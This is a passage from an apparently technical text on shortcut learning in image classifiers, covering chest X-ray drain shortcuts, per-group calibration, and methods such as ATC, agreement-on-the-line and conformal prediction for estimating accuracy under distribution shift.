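A more persistent case is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. A classifier can score well by detecting drains, but the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have drains yet. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text. Five did better on a precision-recall measure when the patients with pneumothorax had drains. All six were overconfident, and three gave every X-ray a probability of about 0.5, although only about one in ten showed the disease.

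In August 2026, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues examined one of those three models more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They kept MedCLIP's image network fixed and trained new linear classifiers on the outputs of its layers. AUROC here is the chance that an X-ray with the disease scores above one without it. The final classifier for pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without.

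Their calibration curves, which are reliability diagrams for the predicted probability of disease, showed that the classifier was clearly overconfident on X-rays both with and without drains, though slightly less so on those with drains. Overconfidence has many causes, so these curves are weak evidence of a shortcut. The confidence at each layer was more suggestive. It was similar for X-rays with and without drains up to the thirteenth of 16 blocks, then diverged. Among patients without pneumothorax, it was then higher for those with a drain. Earlier experiments had found that shortcuts confined to a small area of the image, such as an artificial red square, also appear in late layers.

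The AUROC gap of 0.028 is small compared with an earlier result that Pedersen and colleagues cite, in which a network scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. The smaller gap does not show that MedCLIP depends less on drains, because some of the labels are unreliable. For patients without pneumothorax, the drain labels came from another network. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images closely, three had a visible drain despite the label "no drain". Such errors mix the two groups and can make the difference between them look smaller than it is.

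### Calibration within each group

Calibration can reveal a shortcut if measured separately for cases with and without the shortcut, on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Kina and Petersen (2026) did this for a pneumothorax classifier in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. On a test set where drains were equally common among patients with and without the disease, the classifier overestimated the risk for patients with drains and underestimated it for those without.

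They attribute this to correct learning from unrepresentative data. In the training data, the disease was far more common among patients with drains than among those without, so a well-calibrated classifier had to give patients with drains higher probabilities. The remedy is to recalibrate each group as if the disease were equally common in both. This is the correction for label shift described earlier, applied within each group.

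In the bird example, the correction removes the background's contribution exactly. The classifier that uses both features gives a landbird shape on water a 0.68 probability of being a waterbird, or odds of 19 to 9. Dividing the odds by 19 leaves 1 to 9, a probability of 0.10, which is what the shape classifier would give. However, the correction cannot help the classifier that uses only the background. Its odds of 19 to 1 become even, so every picture gets 0.5.

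Kina and Petersen tried the method on a standard network trained on data in which 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. They measured AUROC separately for cases that fit this pattern and cases that contradict it.

| | Cases that fit the pattern | Cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| After recalibration | 0.73 | 0.73 |

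Before the correction, the network usually ranked a patient with only a drain above a patient with only the disease. The improvement to an AUROC of 0.73 suggests that its output still contained information about the disease, which the drain had outweighed. With 25 X-rays in each of the four combinations of disease and drain, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. The improvement is therefore far too large to be chance, but comparisons with similar methods are less certain. The correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

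### Tests aimed at shortcuts

The most direct test is to measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and suspected shortcut. In the bird example, the background classifier is right on 100% of matching pictures and 0% of mismatched ones, while the shape classifier is right on 90% of both. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports almost the same pattern in trained networks. When settings were chosen by ordinary validation accuracy, the networks were nearly perfect on the common combinations and wrong on almost all of the rare ones. Accuracy on each combination has to be measured on held-out data, because many of these networks had memorised the rare training pictures and classified them perfectly.

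A validation set contains few examples of rare groups unless someone deliberately collects more. According to *SAGE* (2026), the Waterbirds validation set has 133 pictures of waterbirds on land out of 1,199. A random sample in the training proportions would have contained about 14, too few to measure accuracy on that group well.

Group tests can also show that a remedy works. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) presents a training method that keeps accuracy above 90% in the worst group even when every bird in the training set has the matching background. Measuring this required a test set that contains mismatched birds.

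Guarantees about uncertainty also need to be broken down by group. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, using a threshold chosen on held-out data so that the set contains the correct label at a fixed rate. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, aimed for a rate of 90% on Waterbirds. With one threshold for all pictures, an ordinary model's sets contained the correct label for 89% of test pictures overall but only 51% of waterbirds on land. With a separate threshold for each group, the rate for the worst group averaged between 86% and 88% in all eight pairings of network and dataset. The classifier was unchanged but returned both labels more often for the difficult group, which reflects its uncertainty better but doesn't help identify the bird. This method also requires knowing which groups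 matter.

A second kind of test changes the suspected shortcut and leaves everything else unchanged. A new background should not change how a bird is classified, so the engineer can count changed answers without knowing the correct labels. In the bird example, swapping water for land changes every answer from the background classifier and none from the shape classifier. Separating birds from backgrounds by hand would be slow, but *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a system that learned to do it for the whole Waterbirds training set from 287 hand-labelled examples. The system was built to create better training pictures, but the same swaps could serve as a test.

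Edited pictures can look unnatural, and a network may react to the editing itself. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap cut the network's odds of disease for the first X-ray by a factor of about 280, enough to lower a probability of 0.99 to 0.26, and raised the odds for the second by a factor of about a million. To control for the effect of editing, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which almost never changed the odds as much. The markers clearly mattered for these two X-rays, but one pair isn't enough to estimate their average effect.

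Data from another site can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, as the Spanish X-rays did. But a fall in accuracy does not identify its cause, so DeGrave and colleagues had to rule out other explanations. For example, accuracy still fell when they tested simpler networks and when they counted only the X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

Good results at a new site are also inconclusive, because the site may share the shortcut. At a second lakeside reserve where 95% of backgrounds match, the background classifier would again be right 95% of the time. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays had passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as the original ones. If either is related to the disease at both places, a network can use it and still pass the external test.

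Engineers can also examine the data before training the classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell the COVID-19 cases in a dataset from the others, that property is available as a shortcut. Both properties were shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, but neither was a shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. A dataset without these two shortcuts could still have others, such as markers or drains.

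## When confidence can predict accuracy on new data

Most tests for shortcuts need either labelled pictures from the new setting or a guess about which feature to change. Unlabelled pictures are easier to collect, and a classifier's outputs on them often predict its accuracy to within a few percentage points. This is the strongest argument for treating confidence as evidence that a classifier generalises to a changed distribution.

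### Average confidence

If a classifier is calibrated on new pictures, its average confidence on them equals its accuracy. Suppose its confidence is 0.85 on 30 of 100 new pictures and 0.60 on the other 70. The average is 0.675, so we can estimate its accuracy as 67.5% without labelling any of them.

Average confidence can match accuracy even without perfect calibration, because overconfidence on some pictures can cancel underconfidence on others. But a temperature fitted on old data often leaves a network overconfident on changed data, and the estimate is then too high by the average overconfidence. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which uses such averages to monitor safety classifiers, notes that the estimate is unbiased when the scores are calibrated on current data, and that drift makes this calibration worse.

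In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that the average confidence of a DenseNet trained on ImageNet missed its true accuracy on corrupted pictures by 24.6 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling on ordinary pictures reduced the error to 8.5 points. Calibrating on old data thus made the estimate for new data much better, but still not dependable.

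### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a different estimate, average thresholded confidence (ATC). The engineer measures accuracy on held-out labelled pictures, then finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of those pictures scoring above $t$ equals that accuracy. The estimated accuracy on new pictures is the share that score above $t$.

Suppose a classifier is right on eight of ten held-out pictures, and its confidences are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.70, such as 0.65, leaves eight pictures above it. If half the new pictures have confidence above 0.65, the estimated accuracy on the new pictures is 50%. The eight held-out pictures above the threshold don't have to be the eight the classifier got right, since only the totals need to match.

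The score can be the confidence or the negative entropy of the output. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on old data. In the last two rows, the classifier was trained on broad classes using some sub-classes and tested on others, such as new breeds of dog.

| New data | Average confidence | ATC with confidence | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
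| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 12.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, new sub-classes | 26.1 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new sub-classes | 29.9 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

Estimating accuracy by labelling 100 random pictures from the new setting gives an average error of about 3.7 points when the true accuracy is 70%. ATC does about as well in the first four rows without any new labels. It does much worse in the last two, and the engineer can't tell this from the unlabelled pictures.

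ATC can even track the accuracy a classifier loses by relying on a shortcut. Garg and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier with one stable feature and one shortcut. Suppose a bird's shape adds between 0 and 4 points to the correct class's score, with every value equally likely. The background adds 1 point when it matches the bird and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. Pictures with matching backgrounds score between 1 and 5, so the classifier gets them all right. Mismatched ones score between −1 and 3, and the classifier gets the quarter below zero wrong.

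If 10% of the held-out pictures are mismatched, the error rate is 2.5%. Confidence depends on the distance from zero, and 2.5% of pictures lie within 0.5 of zero, so the threshold is set at a distance of 0.5. At a new site where half the pictures are mismatched, 12.5% of all pictures lie within that distance, and the error rate is also 12.5%. The estimate stays correct because mistakes and low confidences both occur only in mismatched pictures, and at the same rate.

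The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some use of the stable feature and that this feature's distribution does not change. If fog at the new site limits the shape's contribution to between 0 and 1, the classifier gets every mismatched picture wrong, but only half of them fall below the threshold. The true accuracy is 50%, but ATC estimates it at 75%.

### Disagreement between two networks

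Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network design twice with different random seeds and counted how often the two copies gave different labels to unlabelled pictures. If each copy mislabels 30% of the pictures, their disagreement could range from 0%, if they make identical mistakes, to 60%, if they never mislabel the same picture. In practice, disagreement was close to the error rate. For 18-layer ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, error averaged 33.7% and disagreement 30.7% when only the random start differed. When the training pictures also differed, the averages were 33.6% and 34.8%.

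Calibration explains why the two can be equal. Imagine training a great many networks and letting each vote on every picture. Take the pictures for which a share $q$ of the networks vote waterbird. Two networks chosen at random disagree on such a picture with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

If the votes are calibrated, a share $q$ of these pictures show waterbirds. A random network is wrong on $1-q$ of the waterbirds and on $q$ of the landbirds, so its error rate is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, the same as the disagreement rate. With $q = 0.8$, both are 0.32. The two rates are equal for every value of $q$, so average disagreement equals average error. This is the error of a single network, whereas the majority vote would be wrong on only 20% of the group with $q = 0.8$.

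The proof applies to any distribution on which the votes are calibrated, including one that differs from the training distribution. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others, using the same seven classes throughout. Disagreement between pretrained networks approximately matched their error, except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

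Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on new data, one has to check that the votes are calibrated on that data. This check requires labels, which would give the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this point. Kirsch and Gal also show that the disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities. The result therefore holds for any suitably calibrated model and rests on the same assumption as average confidence.

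They then tested whether this assumption holds. For 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, both on the CIFAR-10 test set and on a related dataset that adds downscaled ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest on the pictures where an estimate matters most. However, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off as disagreement increased, so the relation between the two is steadier than the calibration argument can explain.

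In tests by Garg and colleagues, accuracy estimates based on disagreement between networks were off by 6.3 points on corrupted ImageNet images and by 23.5 points on images of living things from new sub-classes. The error can be even larger when the networks rely on the same shortcut, because if they never disagree, their estimated accuracy is 100%.

### Agreement on the line

A later method drops the assumption that disagreement equals error and uses a pattern across many networks instead. On many pairs of old and new datasets, networks that are more accurate on the old data are more accurate on the new data by a predictable amount. After a transformation that stretches values near 0 and 1, the two accuracies fall close to a straight line:

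$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Finding $a$ and $b$ would normally take labels from the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when accuracies follow such a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree follow almost the same one. Agreement needs no labels, so an engineer can fit the line to it and then use the line to convert a network's old accuracy into an estimate of its new accuracy.

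For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, while the line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

Baek and colleagues refined this by also using each network's agreement with the others. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the refined method and of ATC. The second column shows how well a straight line fits the agreement rates, where 1 is a perfect fit.

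| New data | Fit of agreement line ($R^2$) | Agreement method | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The second column shows the method's main advantage over ATC. If the fit is poor, the engineer can tell that the estimate may be unreliable before anyone labels a picture. The method needs several networks, but these can be checkpoints saved during a single training run, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

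Baek and colleagues found that the two lines match for neural networks, but did not find this for other kinds of classifier. The match can also fail for networks. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that when the data contain a spurious correlation, both lines bend and agreement lies above accuracy, so an estimate based on agreement would tend to be too high. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that when noisy labels are combined with a shortcut, higher accuracy on old data can go with lower accuracy on new data. For large pretrained models, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the match depends on how the copies differ. Starting each copy's final layer from different random values worked best, while other ways of varying the copies could leave them agreeing too often on new data.

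### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators on 29 changed datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each estimator ranked the models by true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the estimator ranked the models correctly, but its accuracy estimates could still have large errors. The last column counts the estimators with a correlation above 0.7.

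| New data | ATC | Agreement on the line | Estimators above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Objects against new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays of women with disease | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

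A change of background does little harm to these methods on NICO++ but makes them fail badly on Waterbirds. Yu and colleagues suggest that in NICO++ the relation between picture and label mostly stays the same when the background changes. In Waterbirds, the networks have learned to use the background, and they can be confidently wrong when it misleads them.

The last three tests are also unusual because each contains a single class. One estimator compares the mix of predicted labels with the mix of true labels in the old data, and it ranked the Waterbirds networks almost exactly backwards (−0.96). This is expected, because a network that got every picture right would label them all waterbirds, a mix very unlike the old one. But the single class can't explain every failure. Yu and colleagues tested five other estimators, including ATC and agreement, on one class at a time in data without a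 strong shortcut, and the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key role.

Changes in class frequency also make these estimates less accurate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, trained networks on data with some classes much rarer than others. Such networks are often overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, so a single threshold suits neither. Giving each predicted class its own threshold lowered ATC's average error over 197 shifts from 4.4 to 3.5 points. When the new pictures came only from the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, class-specific corrections reduced the estimators' average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most purposes.

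Two other studies found similar weaknesses. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence was more sensitive to changes in the frequencies of predicted labels than a method that uses the training data's class frequencies as its reference. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tried to choose the best network for blood-cell images from a new source. With equal numbers of each cell type, a score based on the mix of predicted labels ranked the networks well (0.89), far better than accuracy on the old images did (0.27). The score consistently failed when some cell types were more common than others, as they are in patients.

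Thresholding is still one of the better options. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) found that ATC and other estimators designed for predicting accuracy usually beat methods adapted from related problems, which gave erratic results. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models, then sets a threshold in much the same way as ATC.

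### Two worlds with the same data

Better estimators could reduce many of these errors, but none can remove them all, as a simple example shows. Suppose a classifier uses only the background, and in training the background always matches the bird's shape, with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. At the new site, the two conflict in half the pictures, for example when a bird with a waterbird's shape is on land.

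If the correct labels follow the shape, the classifier is wrong on every conflicting picture, and its accuracy is 50%. If they follow the background, its accuracy is 100%. Labelling birds by background would be odd, but the background could determine the correct label in other tasks, such as labelling habitats.

The engineer has the same labelled training pictures, the same unlabelled new pictures and the same classifier outputs in both worlds, so any method must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 75% is wrong by 25 points in each, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 25 in one of them. Collecting more unlabelled pictures would not reduce this worst-case error.

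A detector that uses both features could flag the conflicting pictures, since none appeared in training, but the flag would not show whether the classifier labels them correctly.

Disagreement between networks has the same limit. Suppose half of all trained networks use the background and half use the shape. On each conflicting picture the votes split evenly, and in either world half of those pictures show waterbirds, so the votes are calibrated. Average disagreement is 25%, which equals the average error. But in each world one kind of network is perfect and the other is wrong half the time, and we cannot tell which is which from the disagreement.

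Garg and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the classifier, one can work out its accuracy on new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data only if the assumptions about the shift determine $p(y \mid x)$ for the new pictures. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual assumption as covariate shift, in which $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. This assumption permits importance weighting when the old data include pictures like the new ones. In the example, it doesn't determine the labels of the conflicting pictures, because the old data contain none. One labelled conflicting picture would be enough to decide between these two worlds.

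### Calibration in several environments

Labels from more than one training environment can help detect when a classifier relies on a feature that is less predictive in some environments. Suppose backgrounds match the birds in 95% of pictures at one site and 80% at another. A background classifier with confidence 0.95 is calibrated at the first site but overconfident at the second. With confidence 0.875, it is calibrated on equal numbers of pictures pooled from both sites, but off by 0.075 at each. No single confidence is calibrated at both sites, whereas a shape classifier with 90% accuracy at every site can use 0.90 everywhere.

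Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem. It resembles multicalibration with environments as the groups, but here the aim is to rule out shortcuts. The conditions are strict:

- Given the label, the stable features and the shortcut features each follow a normal distribution. The stable features' distribution is the same in every environment, while the shortcuts' means and covariances can change.
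- The share of each class is the same everywhere, and the classifier applies an invertible function to a weighted sum of the features.
- There are more than twice as many training environments as shortcut features.
- The environments differ enough from one another, which Wald and colleagues call general position.

If such a classifier is perfectly calibrated in every training environment, its weight on every shortcut feature is zero, so it stays calibrated in any new environment of the same kind.

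With a single shortcut, the theorem needs at least three environments. If we plot the shortcut's variance against its mean, with one point per environment, the last condition fails when all the points lie on one sloping line or are identical. Two points always lie on a line, but three would do so only by chance. The theorem by Ming and colleagues, in which a shortcut looks stable in every environment, applies when there are no more environments than background features. A photograph may have thousands of such features, and few datasets have that many environments.

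Calibration alone is also too weak a goal, because a constant prediction can achieve it, so Wald and colleagues combine it with accuracy. Their main method, CLOvE, adds a penalty to the usual training loss for each environment:

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} (c_i - \hat{p}_i)(c_j - \hat{p}_j)\,K(\hat{p}_i, \hat{p}_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of pictures from that environment, $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence on picture $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The function $K$ is larger for pairs with similar confidence. The penalty grows when answers with similar confidence are all overconfident or all underconfident, and it reaches zero only with perfect calibration.

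They also tried two forms of isotonic regression that leave the network unchanged. One fits the pooled data, and the other minimises the error in the worst environment. The table shows accuracy in places that were not in the training data when each method starts from an ordinarily trained network.

| Accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | Pooled isotonic | Worst-case isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
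| Satellite images, worst unseen region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tissue slides, unseen hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |

The gain on satellite images is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was less than 2 points for both the uncorrected network and CLOvE. On tissue slides, the uncorrected network's accuracy varied by 14 points over four runs, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

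Calibration was also useful for choosing between models. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on coloured digits and reversed the link between colour and digit in the test data. Average ECE over the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy on the test data, compared with −0.59 for a competing measure of stability. This is good evidence that checking calibration across environments can reveal a shortcut, provided that the shortcut's reliability varies between them. The background classifier would pass this check if backgrounds matched in 95% of pictures at both bird sites.

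Wald and colleagues regard their theory as motivation more than as a full justification, because it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and offers a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the classifier. The engineer chooses an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, say 10%, and sets aside $n$ labelled pictures not used in training. Each picture's score is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, so a high score means a poor answer.

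The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. With 99 pictures and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th score. For a new picture, the system returns every class whose score is at most $\hat{q}$. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.7, it returns every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A clear picture with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 gets one label, and a foggy one with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both.

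Write $C(x)$ for the set of labels returned for picture $x$. The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee requires the held-out pictures and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new picture's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores, so it falls in the first 90 with probability 0.9. The guarantee also holds for a poor classifier, but the prediction sets are larger.

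Coverage is different from accuracy, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues point out, but with two classes it still limits the errors. A set with both labels always contains the correct one. If 80% of pictures get a single label and sets miss the correct label at most 10% of the time, at most 12.5% of the single labels are wrong.

The guarantee is an average over both possible held-out sets and pictures. With 99 held-out pictures, the coverage that a particular set produces has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage of 90% could also mean 99% for close-ups and 81% for distant shots, if the two are equally common. This is how the prediction sets on Waterbirds could come close to their target overall but fall far short for waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group still guarantees only average coverage within that group.

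If the data change, exchangeability fails and coverage can fall sharply. The earlier classifier uses only the background and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. With 99 held-out pictures, the 90th score will almost always be 0.05, so the system returns one label per picture. Coverage is 95% at the old site and 50% at a site where the background matches the label half the time.

Importance weighting can restore the guarantee under covariate shift if the engineer knows each picture's weight $w(x)$. Held-out picture $i$ and the new picture $x$ get the shares

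$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

The threshold is now the lowest score for which the shares of the held-out pictures scoring at or below it add up to at least $1-\alpha$. If distant shots rise from 50% to 90% of pictures, each held-out distant shot counts nine times as much as a close-up, so the threshold adjusts to the new mix. If the weights are estimated, the guarantee holds only approximately.

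When a new picture's share of the total weight exceeds $\alpha$, the held-out pictures can't reach the required total, and the system returns every label. This happens if 99 held-out pictures have a total weight of 99 and the new one has a weight of 20, or 17% of the combined weight. In the two-world example, conflicting pictures never occurred in training, so their weight has no upper limit. The system would return both labels for each, which would include the correct one whether the labels follow the shape or the background, but someone else would have to decide which bird it is.
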